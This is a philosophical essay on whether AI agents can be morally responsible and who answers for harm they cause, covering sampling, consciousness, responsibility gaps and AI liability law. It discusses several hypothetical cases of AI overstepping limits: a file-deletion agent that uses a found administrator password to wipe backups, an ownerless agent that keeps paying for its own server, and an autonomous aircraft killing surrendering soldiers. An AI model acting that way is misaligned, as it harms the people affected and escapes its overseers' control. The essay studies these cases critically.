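Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, sets a higher standard. His argument concerns transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and runs as follows:

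1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments.
2. To make commitments, an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers lack such states and cannot take their actions as their own.
5. Therefore, they are not morally responsible.

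Keshet explains the second premise by comparing a person with a thermometer. A thermometer that reads 22 °C is about the temperature only because people use it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, because the thought meant something to her. Someone who promises to visit a friend understands that she has committed herself, and if she doesn't go, she can recognise that she has broken her word. Keshet thinks a language model has no point of view from which what it writes could mean something to it. It may write that people ought to keep their promises and then, in another conversation, justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

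The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Keshet supports it partly by saying that models learn to predict the next word in human writing and do not sample their own outputs during training. That is true of the first stage of training, but developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Keshet's argument therefore relies on an incomplete account of training, though this doesn't show that the model owns any commitments.

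List's point about levels also applies here, since a woman can make a promise even though a description of the neurons in her brain would not include it. Keshet replies to functionalists that the right organisation does not by itself make a system's states meaningful to the system. He suggests that meaning requires some grounding in sensing or experiencing the world, and thinks models that process images and sound still have too little of this grounding.

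### A 70 per cent chance of approval

Suppose the council's model has to answer with a single word. After reading the woman's application, it gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3. The computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and answers "approve" if the number is below 0.7. It draws 0.82, so the answer is "refuse".

In Keshet's view, this was not a choice. The random draw makes the outcome uncertain without making the refusal the model's own. If the computer always took the more probable word, the refusal would still not be a choice, because the model would not have committed itself to anything.

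List thinks that neither randomness nor its absence settles whether a system has free will. But his third condition leads to much the same conclusion about this refusal. A mental state makes the difference to an action only if the agent would not have performed the action without that state, and would perform it again with the same state in similar circumstances. The second requirement is not met here, because whatever beliefs and goals the model had when it read the application would have led to approval seven times in ten. The random number made the difference, so the model did not control this refusal, even if it controls other things it does.

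Someone might say that the model at least controlled the odds. A doctor who tosses a coin to choose between two treatments is responsible for the result, but that is because she decided to toss it. The model did not decide to leave the matter to chance. Whoever set it up did, and they can also change the odds with a setting called the temperature, *T*:

P(refuse) = 0.3^(1/*T*) / (0.7^(1/*T*) + 0.3^(1/*T*))

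At a temperature of 1, the chance of refusal is 30 per cent. At 0.5 it falls to about 16 per cent, and at 2 it rises to about 40 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost never refuses. The woman's chances therefore depend partly on the temperature, which somebody set or left at its default.

Now suppose the model writes out its reasons before it answers. In 70 per cent of runs it mentions the exception for people whose health is at risk, and then gives "approve" a probability of 0.99. In the other 30 per cent it mentions only the missing proof of income, and gives "approve" a probability of 0.02. The overall chance of approval is

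0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.699

which is almost the same as before. But chance now mainly affects which considerations the model writes down, and those considerations very nearly settle the answer. On List's account, this gives the model a much better claim to control the refusal. If it had taken the exception into account, it would almost certainly have paid, and if it considered only the missing document in a similar case, it would almost certainly refuse again. This assumes that the written reasons really guide the answer. Researchers could check by adding a sentence about the exception to the model's reasoning and seeing whether the refusal became an approval.

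Keshet thinks reasoning of this kind makes no essential difference, because the same process produces every step. One of his examples is a system that generates several answers and picks the most common. If the one-word model's decision were the majority of five independent answers, it would approve the grant about 84 per cent of the time. Keshet is right that such a vote makes the result more reliable but involves no commitment.

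His argument is weaker against a model whose reasons guide its answer. A human clerk might forget the exception too, since what comes to her mind is also partly a matter of luck. We would still hold her responsible, partly because she knew that she ought to check the rules and partly because, when the woman complains, we can expect the clerk to admit that she should have looked, pay the grant and be more careful next time. The agent might also apologise and pay, but when the next application arrives, it will be just as likely to miss the exception unless somebody has changed its instructions or it has saved a note to itself.

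Such a note would bring the agent closer to owning its decisions, since a conclusion it reached on Monday would guide what it did on Thursday. Keshet could answer that the note means nothing to the agent. But if he would accept no amount of consistency, self-correction or memory as evidence of commitment, his objection is the older one that nothing a computer does can mean anything to the computer, and it has little to do with sampling.

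### Does a moral agent have to feel?

Some philosophers think the agent could not understand what it had done to the woman unless it could feel. Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, starts from the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. Suppose someone asks a zombie to stop standing on their foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to that reason, since it has never felt pain. The zombie might have a list of values with a number for the importance of each, but she argues that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

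She argues that algorithms are like zombies in this respect. One of her examples is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by searching poor districts for people who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. The software cannot wonder whether it is right to prey on these people, and it cannot give up the work for something more ethical.

Véliz also says that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This no longer fits language models well, since the woman might get the council's agent to change its answer just by pointing out the exception. Véliz could reply that the woman's health still wouldn't matter to the agent, which is the more important part of her argument.

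Himma also thinks moral agency requires consciousness. He argues that free choice and knowledge of right and wrong both presuppose it, and that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things such as pride and shame. The claim about praise and punishment is easier to accept, but it doesn't show that free choice or moral knowledge requires consciousness. A being could know what it ought to do even if punishing it for failing were pointless.

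Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, seem to take the opposite view. They argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. It only has to meet their conditions for being an agent, such as adapting its behaviour, and be able to cause good or evil. It is morally good if all its actions stay within a threshold, and evil if any action crosses it. If the threshold for the heating agent is never refusing someone in danger, it is an evil moral agent by their account.

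But Floridi and Sanders would not say the heating agent deserves blame. They distinguish being the source of something evil from being responsible for it, which also requires the right mental states. They could agree with Himma that blaming it would be a mistake, and disagree mainly about whether to call it a moral agent. Véliz thinks their use of the term is empty, since the point of identifying a moral agent is to know whom to praise or blame. Brey (2014) suggests a different term, "moral factor", for things that affect moral outcomes, whether or not they are moral agents.

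The choice of words can have practical consequences. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* makes agency depend on the level at which someone describes a system. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that a user may see a system making its own decisions while its designer sees a table of instructions that the system can't modify. The paper argues that such a system is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility. The numbers in a language model also normally stay fixed while it works, but its designers can't read them as instructions, so its decisions may surprise the designers almost as much as the user.

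### Semler's robot

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) replies in detail to Véliz and Himma. She imagines philosophers and engineers building a robot with every ability a moral agent needs except consciousness, and asks whether anything essential would be missing.

One ability is responding to moral reasons. In Semler's example, a man can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower way that would hurt nobody. He has to notice that someone would get hurt, count this against the quick way and let it affect what he does. He must also be able to choose differently when the reasons are different. Feelings often help people do these things, but Semler sees no reason why a system could not do them without feelings. For instance, a robot could recognise an injury from a description and give it weight because it had a goal of avoiding harm.

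Véliz makes a similar case about understanding. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but people can still understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. She accepts that people can sympathise with pains they have never had. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour, for example, because he has felt pain himself. She thinks only a being that has never felt anything would be unable to understand why causing suffering is wrong.

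Semler replies that having been a little sad doesn't make someone understand depression, so such limited experience can't be what makes moral understanding possible. That doesn't seem to follow. A burnt finger won't teach a child what it is like to lose a parent, but it may teach her that some things are bad for the person they happen to, and she could then apply this idea much more widely. Véliz still has to explain why a being could not learn the same idea from what other people say and do. Semler admits that her own view is partly speculative, because no being yet has moral understanding without consciousness.

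### What psychopaths understand

Psychopaths are a partial test case, because they can be highly intelligent while showing little guilt, remorse or sympathy. Véliz draws on the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that psychopaths do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and so are not full moral agents. In her view, they can report what other people consider wrong but have no moral convictions of their own.

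Psychologists have tested whether psychopaths can distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Most people think talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting another child would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. In 1995 James Blair reported that psychopathic patients in British secure hospitals did not make this distinction. They tended to treat breaches of convention as moral wrongs too, possibly because they wanted to seem reformed.

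Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to rule out this explanation in 2012. They made 109 offenders sort acts into the two categories, so nobody could condemn everything. The offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, although some specific traits did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

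This supports Semler's suggestion that psychopaths may understand morality and just be bad moral agents. She adds that if they are not moral agents at all, the reason could be poor self-government rather than lack of feeling. Véliz points to evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain also tend to be more callous, as we would expect if people partly learn to care about others' pain from their own. But this is a correlation, and something else could cause both traits.

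The research suggests that people can recognise wrongs with little guilt or sympathy. But even very callous psychopaths have felt pain, anger and pleasure throughout their lives, so it doesn't show whether a being that had never felt anything could recognise wrongs. Véliz can accept these findings without giving up her view, because she claims only that feeling is necessary for moral agency.

Psychopaths also tend to be good at working out what others feel but bad at sharing it. A language model can infer from a letter that its writer is cold and frightened. It may have a functional emotion that responds to her danger, but there is no good evidence that it feels anything. Courts generally hold psychopathic offenders responsible, so in practice the law does not treat a lack of sympathy as an excuse. But a language model may not mind being punished, whereas a psychopath sent to prison will.

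### Resenting a machine

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson described responsibility in terms of how people feel about one another. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you will resent it only in the second case. Resentment is a response to the other person's attitude toward you, and so is gratitude when someone goes out of their way to help. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes, and thought that holding people responsible largely consists of being prepared to feel them.

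We stop resenting someone when we learn that they were pushed or didn't know what they were doing. With a small child or a person who is severely mentally ill, we may set such feelings aside more generally and think about how to manage, treat or train that person. Strawson called this the objective attitude, and engineers usually take it toward a faulty machine.

The woman might well resent the heating agent, but her resentment would be fitting only if the agent had shown her ill will or indifference. Véliz thinks that an algorithm cannot have good or ill will because it isn't sentient. Someone who accepts List's account might answer that an agent which noted the danger to her health and gave it no weight was indifferent to her. But her broken boiler was indifferent to her too, and indifference offends us in a clerk because we think the clerk could and should have cared. The woman's resentment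 would therefore be fitting only if it was reasonable to expect the agent to care about her.

Blame might still be useful. Suppose she writes to the agent, "You knew I was ill and you left me in the cold." It reconsiders, pays the grant and saves a note about the exception. Some philosophers would see such results as a reason to extend the practice of blame to machines. But she could probably have got the same result by writing "The health exception applies", which corrects the agent without blaming it.

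Reproaching a human clerk can do more. The clerk may feel bad about the cold flat for weeks, and this may make her more careful with other applications, including ones that no rule covers. The woman may also want the clerk to be sorry for wronging her, as well as to put things right. Semler's robot could admit that it had done wrong, explain why and offer compensation, but if regret has to be felt, it could not regret anything.

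Punishment faces a similar problem. Floridi and Sanders suggest that people could monitor and modify harmful artificial agents, disconnect them, or delete them without a backup. These may be sensible precautions, but they belong to Strawson's objective attitude, like recalling cars with bad brakes. Véliz says that locking up a robot would be "mere staging", because losing freedom is a punishment only for a being that values it.

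If engineers built a machine with needs, as Man and Damasio have proposed, people might be able to make it suffer a real loss. But being able to suffer would not be enough to make punishing it just, since a dog can suffer and still not deserve to suffer for biting a postman.

Behdadi and Munthe recommend asking how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral responsibility, instead of debating whether machines are moral agents. The council could, for example, require its agent to give reasons for every refusal, reconsider when someone objects and keep a record of its mistakes. These requirements would be useful even if the agent felt nothing, and the council could impose them without blaming it. Véliz warns that blaming the agent could let the people who built and deployed it escape responsibility.

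### Which differences matter?

We can test whether a difference between people and machines matters to responsibility by imagining a person who resembles the machine in that respect. A judge who can move only her eyes, and who dictates her judgments by blinking, is as responsible for them as any other judge, so lacking limbs does not excuse an AI agent. Predictability is not an excuse either, since an official who always turns down foreigners is just as much to blame if everyone knew he would. A clerk who carelessly refuses a grant is responsible for the refusal even though processing grants was her employer's idea, so the fact that someone else gave an AI agent its task is not enough to excuse it.

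Randomness matters to responsibility only when it takes a decision out of the agent's control, as it did when a single random draw settled the woman's application. A model whose reasons reliably guided its answers could have more control over its decisions than a tired clerk.

Memory makes more of a difference. If a clerk forgot each day's work overnight, we could correct her decisions, but we could hardly expect her to answer for them a week later or learn from them. An AI agent without lasting memory is in much the same position. Engineers can give agents such memory, and an agent that kept track of its mistakes and acted on what it had learned would be more fully answerable than most are now.

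We cannot test the importance of feeling in this way, because every ordinary person has felt something. How much feeling matters depends on what we mean by responsibility. If it means being able to control one's actions in light of moral reasons, Semler's robot could qualify, and today's AI agents may already have some of the necessary abilities. If it means being an agent that others can fittingly resent, punish and forgive, then a responsible agent probably has to feel. We expect a human clerk to meet both requirements and rarely have to ask which matters more. With better reasoning and a longer memory, the heating agent might meet the first requirement and still not be sorry for what happened to the woman.

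## Who answers for the harm an AI agent does?

If the council's heating agent cannot deserve blame for refusing the grant, the woman in the cold flat will want to know which person does. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody deserves it. Philosophers now use "responsibility gap" for any case in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

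### Matthias's argument

With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what to expect, and in this way the manufacturer hands control over to her. If a candle burns down the house, we hold whoever lit it responsible, but if it explodes, we hold its maker responsible. Matthias thinks that machines which learn break this arrangement. With a premise about the machine added, his argument is:

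1. We can justly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or prevent some of what it does.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. Therefore, when such behaviour causes harm, we cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

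One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had adjusted its own settings. The long wait was not exactly a defect either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

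Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. It may be the more important one. A man who fires a rifle into a wood for fun can't predict where the bullet will go, and that makes him more to blame if it hits someone. People can often decide whether to release an unpredictable machine and limit how much damage it could do, even if they can't control what it does next.

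*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to today's agents, saying that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But nobody has complete control over a dog or an employee, and we still expect owners and employers to take precautions. A responsibility gap remains only if people took every reasonable precaution and the harm happened anyway. We already accept some cases like that. Matthias says that if a technician on Earth steers a rover into a hole during a Martian sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

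### Sparrow on killer robots

Bad luck is a much less acceptable explanation when the machine kills people. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not mistaken them for anyone else, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should face trial when the aircraft does it.

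Sparrow rules out the programmers, because they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. He adds that the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less its choices are the programmers' own, just as parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He also rules out the commander, because the commander's orders did not determine which target the aircraft chose. That leaves the aircraft itself, but Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and he doubts that a machine could suffer in a way that would move us.

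Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because we owe even our enemies that much respect.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too young to be fully responsible. The comparison seems to count against him, because a commander who sends a ten-year-old with a rifle into a village has created the danger, and his lack of control over the child doesn't excuse the deaths that follow. Sparrow could reply that the commander is guilty of sending the child, not of each killing, but the villagers' families would still have someone to accuse. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves the problem, since it already distributes responsibility among many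 people.

### Having to answer without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener goes further and argues that AI produces too much responsibility, not too little. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a careful lorry driver, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver is not at fault, but we would think badly of him if he told the parents that it had nothing to do with him. They can ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not stop in time.

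Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. If a self-driving lorry hits a child, the engineers, the testers, the officials who checked the software and the person using the lorry may all have to answer for it.

This helps the parents, but Matthias could accept it, because Kiener is discussing who owes an explanation and Matthias's argument is mainly about who deserves blame. There is also a practical problem when many people must answer, since each can say that the others should do it.

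### The bakery's missing accounts

Suppose an accounting firm buys an AI agent from a software company. A bookkeeper asks the agent to clear out the files of a client called Harlow, who left in 2019. The firm also has a current client called Harlow & Sons, a bakery. The agent lists 412 files, some of them the bakery's, and asks her to approve their deletion. She has approved thirty such lists that month without a problem, so she clicks "yes". The bakery loses six years of accounts just before a tax inspection.

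| | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (the software company) | In tests, the agent confused clients with similar names about once in 1,000 deletions, and the manual said so | How the agent checks names, what it shows before deleting, and whether deletion is permanent unless someone changes the setting |
| Operator (the firm, through its IT manager) | He had read the manual but had not warned the staff | The agent's permissions and the backups, which he had cancelled to save money |
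| User (the bookkeeper) | There were two Harlows, but she did not know that the agent confused names or that the deletion was permanent | The wording of her request, and her approval |

Nobody intended or foresaw this particular deletion, but that leaves no gap in responsibility. The IT manager knew about the danger and could easily have removed it, so he is probably the most to blame. The developer gave a warning but also chose to make deletion permanent by default. The bookkeeper was a little careless. However, Facal reports that participants at the IVADO symposium doubted whether human oversight is enough when people gradually come to defer to a system that is usually right. If the safety of the files depends on the bookkeeper noticing one bad list among a thousand, the design is at fault.

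Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, say much the same about an AI system that deletes a company's live computer system. A person defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use, and calling the system "autonomous" hides these decisions. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes tracing them by holding whatever receives an input responsible for accepting it. The language model recommended the deletion, but the software around it accepted the recommendation and ran the tool. This shows where a check was missing, but we still have to ask who should have put one there.

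The case for a gap is stronger in a different version of the story. Suppose the agent had never confused two clients in any test and the firm kept backups. While looking for more space, the agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to wipe the backups as well. Nobody predicted that, but anyone who lets software delete things can predict that it may delete the wrong ones, and can keep a copy where the software cannot reach it. The firm would be in the lorry driver's position only if it had kept such a copy and still lost the records. It would then owe the bakery an explanation and perhaps money, though possibly nobody would deserve blame.

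Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the phrase covers four different problems:

- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability.** People cannot explain their own decisions to one another, as when the firm cannot tell the bakery why its files disappeared.
- **Public accountability.** A public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens, for example because it bought its software from a private company.
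- **Active responsibility.** The people who build or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or are unable to do it.

Solving one of these problems may not solve another. Insurance would compensate the bakery, but people might still need a log of the agent's steps to find out what caused the loss. Neither would have made the IT manager warn his staff. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that any single legal or technical fix is enough. They recommend designing the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons. They call this meaningful human control. They also note that large bureaucracies created gaps in blame long before AI.

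### Risky agents without intentions

A court has to decide whether the bakery gets its money even if philosophers still disagree about machine minds. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes a way to avoid that question. Many laws depend on what someone intended, so if AI programs have no intentions, companies might escape those laws by using programs instead of employees.

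Ayres and Balkin recommend two methods that courts already use for people and corporations. Courts can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or they can ignore intentions and ask whether the people who designed, hosted or used the program took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin's general principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

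For badly designed programs, they recommend the test that courts apply to defective products, which weighs risk against usefulness. Similar reasoning applies to the accounting firm. If its agent makes 2,000 deletions a year, one in 1,000 hits the wrong client, and each mistake costs £5,000, the expected loss is

2,000 × 0.001 × £5,000 = £10,000 a year

If backups would have prevented nearly all of that loss for £600 a year, cancelling them was unreasonable, whatever went on inside the agent.

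Legal liability sometimes depends on what a person actually knew. In the United States, to convict someone of making online threats, prosecutors must show that he was aware, to some degree, that others could find his messages threatening. Without this requirement, people might be afraid to say innocent things. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to programs, which have no liberty to protect and no fear of punishment. One could object that companies do fear punishment, and might stop their models from discussing real people at all. That risk is a good reason to set a sensible standard of care, but not to excuse companies that took no care.

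Vaezi (2026), in *Rethinking Agency Theory*, warns that the usual theory of principals and agents assumes agents with free will who can bear responsibility. Ayres and Balkin largely avoid this problem because they put every duty on people and organisations. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making it a legal person. Realists and instrumentalists about belief could both accept such a rule, since it leaves open what the system's states really are.

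### Electronic persons

The alternative is to make the machine itself liable. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the European Commission to consider this. According to the Parliament's summary, the most sophisticated robots might in the long run become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". *Do robots have rights?*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions.

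It was only a recommendation, and the Commission never turned it into law. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018. In 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

An electronic person would also need money to pay for damage. If the software company could make its agent a legal person and give it only £1,000, the bakery might win its case and still get almost nothing. Insurance or a minimum fund could solve this, but the law can require either without making the agent a legal person.

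In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years the law has recognised nonhuman persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. But these have always acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced, whereas an AI agent may act without one.

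*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the harder case of a system with no identifiable owner. Suppose an agent keeps trading and paying for its own server after its owner dies. A victim would want a court to be able to seize the agent's money and stop it. Courts can already arrest a ship to satisfy a claim, though nobody thinks the ship did wrong, and they could treat the ownerless agent in much the same way.

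Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). Air Canada gave some grounds for this worry when it denied liability for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger, in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions (APA Blog's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, 2025). A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and made the airline pay. Corporate personhood shows that legal personhood doesn't have to obscure human responsibility, since courts can punish a company and its directors for the same crime. But owners can also use a separate legal person to limit what they owe.

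### The law in late 2026

California has barred the kind of argument Air Canada made. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the legislature added through AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule took effect on 1 January 2026. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, describes it as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes.

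Under California's AB 316, the software company could not defend itself against the bakery's claim by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that cancelling the backups caused the loss, that others were more at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen what happened. The law therefore does not abolish the responsibility gap, because the victim may still lose if the harm really was unforeseeable.

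Other laws rule out personhood for AI, including one that Utah passed in 2024. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, September 2026) describes a similar proposal, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

American states are also making companies answer for specific kinds of harm. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that from January 2027 New York's attorney general will be able to sue developers whose companion chatbots behave in prohibited ways with children. Penalties could include damages and a shutdown of the chatbot. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Congress has done little, and President Trump has warned the states not to regulate AI.

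Medsker and Virmani note that the European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and that another proposal would delay meaningful enforcement of its AI Act to 2027 or 2028. But a 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product, and it gave member states until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws. None of these measures requires a judge to decide whether a machine has beliefs.

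### Can a swarm be one agent?

Responsibility is harder to assign when many AI agents cause harm together. Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right. Their best-known argument starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to delete a file, and they may delete it only if it is out of date and no law requires keeping it.

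| | Is it out of date? | Is it free of any legal duty to keep it? | Should we delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each agent's own view is consistent. To avoid this, the group could vote on the first two questions and derive the answer to the third from the results. It would then delete the file even though two of its three members thought the file should stay. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. If the file turns out to be important, most members can truthfully say they were against deleting it.

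In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (2026), List says that to be an agent, a group must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with its environment to pursue them. A voting rule alone is not enough. A company can meet all three conditions, but a crowd moving through a public square does not.

By these conditions, some swarms of AI agents plausibly count as group agents. Baronchelli's *AI: the swarm is here* describes OpenAI agents that shared discoveries, divided up their work and rebuilt a way of communicating after they lost it. He calls this collective cognition and says it requires no consciousness in the agents or the swarm. Rebuilding the channel is the most interesting sign of group agency, because it kept the group working together. But each agent may have done so only to get help with its own task, as drivers stuck in snow may clear a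 road together without forming a group agent.

A group can perform well collectively without being an agent. List mentions a study in which Nicholas Miller marked an imaginary "student" who gave whichever exam answer was most common in the class. This student did far better than the average real student, but had no goals and did nothing. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. A hundred and one copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would gain much less from voting.

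List says that corporate liability fills some responsibility gaps, because a court can make a company pay even if no employee is at fault. He asks how anyone could sanction an AI system, which may have no assets. If one company runs the whole swarm, the obvious answer is to make the company pay, whether or not the swarm counts as an agent. Argentina's government has considered recognising companies run by AI. Such a company might have assets to seize, but Rajagopalan would ask which human the authorities could question.

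When the agents involved have many owners, there may be no obvious person to sue. Suppose two hundred landlords each have an agent that negotiates rents, and the agents settle into a pattern that pushes rents up across a city. No landlord asked for the increase, and no single agent could have caused it. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, suggests asking whether the people harmed can reach someone with the authority to put things right. A regulator might be able to change the rules of the rental market even if nobody was to blame for the rise, but it would first need to know whose agents were involved. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that today's agents lack verifiable identities and reliable ways of checking who is giving them instructions, so responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents trigger one another's actions.

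### Why people blame machines

People often respond to machines as though they had minds, regardless of the law. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had more than 2,000 people compare thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God, on eighteen mental capacities. The answers varied mostly along two dimensions, which the psychologists called experience (including hunger, pain and fear) and agency (including self-control, planning and memory). The study measured the capacities people see in a character, not whether it can really act.

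People saw the robot as having some agency but very little experience. They tended to think characters with more agency deserved punishment for doing wrong, and that it was worse to harm characters with more experience. This may explain why people can blame a machine they don't think can suffer, although Sparrow argues that punishing such a machine makes no sense.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more for wrongdoing. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people who was to blame for fatal accidents in cars that a person and a computer drove together. When only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, but when both did, people blamed the computer less than they would have blamed a human in its place. Juries could therefore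 blame the makers of a faulty car too little, even if they don't believe that the car has a mind.

A common explanation for why people see minds everywhere is that we evolved to see them readily. Freire and colleagues describe the idea that mistaking a bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal. They suggest that fluent language now has a similar effect, so that people see a mind behind the words much as they see faces in clouds.

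*The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) tries to explain why people who know that a chatbot has no mind still get the impression that it has one. Throughout human evolution, only living, vulnerable bodies could talk fluently and respond to what others said. Our brains therefore learned to treat such talk as a sign of an agent, and language models now produce it without a body. Macrine predicts that people will respond to the signals a system gives, whatever they believe about it. This is a hypothesis, not yet an experimental result. Researchers could test it by varying how fluent and responsive a chatbot is, telling only some users how it works, and comparing their responses. If Macrine is right, changing the design of chatbots will weaken the impression more than teaching people about them will.

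The hypothesis assumes that current models are not the kind of agent people take them for. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi agrees. Facal reports her view that the more immediate danger is people treating AI systems as if they were already autonomous agents, and trusting them too much, rather than the systems becoming such agents.

Alexis Morin-Martel, who works on trust and moral responsibility, worries about the opposite mistake. At the same symposium he described "agentic distrust", the suspicion that whoever we are dealing with is not a genuine agent. Suppose a tenant complains about a broken heater and gets a long, polite apology by email. He assumes a chatbot wrote it and replies with insults or not at all. If his landlady wrote it herself, he has treated a person who was trying to answer for what she did as an object to manage or ignore. Morin-Martel draws on Strawson's idea that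 holding one another responsible depends on seeing one another as people who can explain and apologise. Seeing others this way becomes harder when any apology might have come from a machine.
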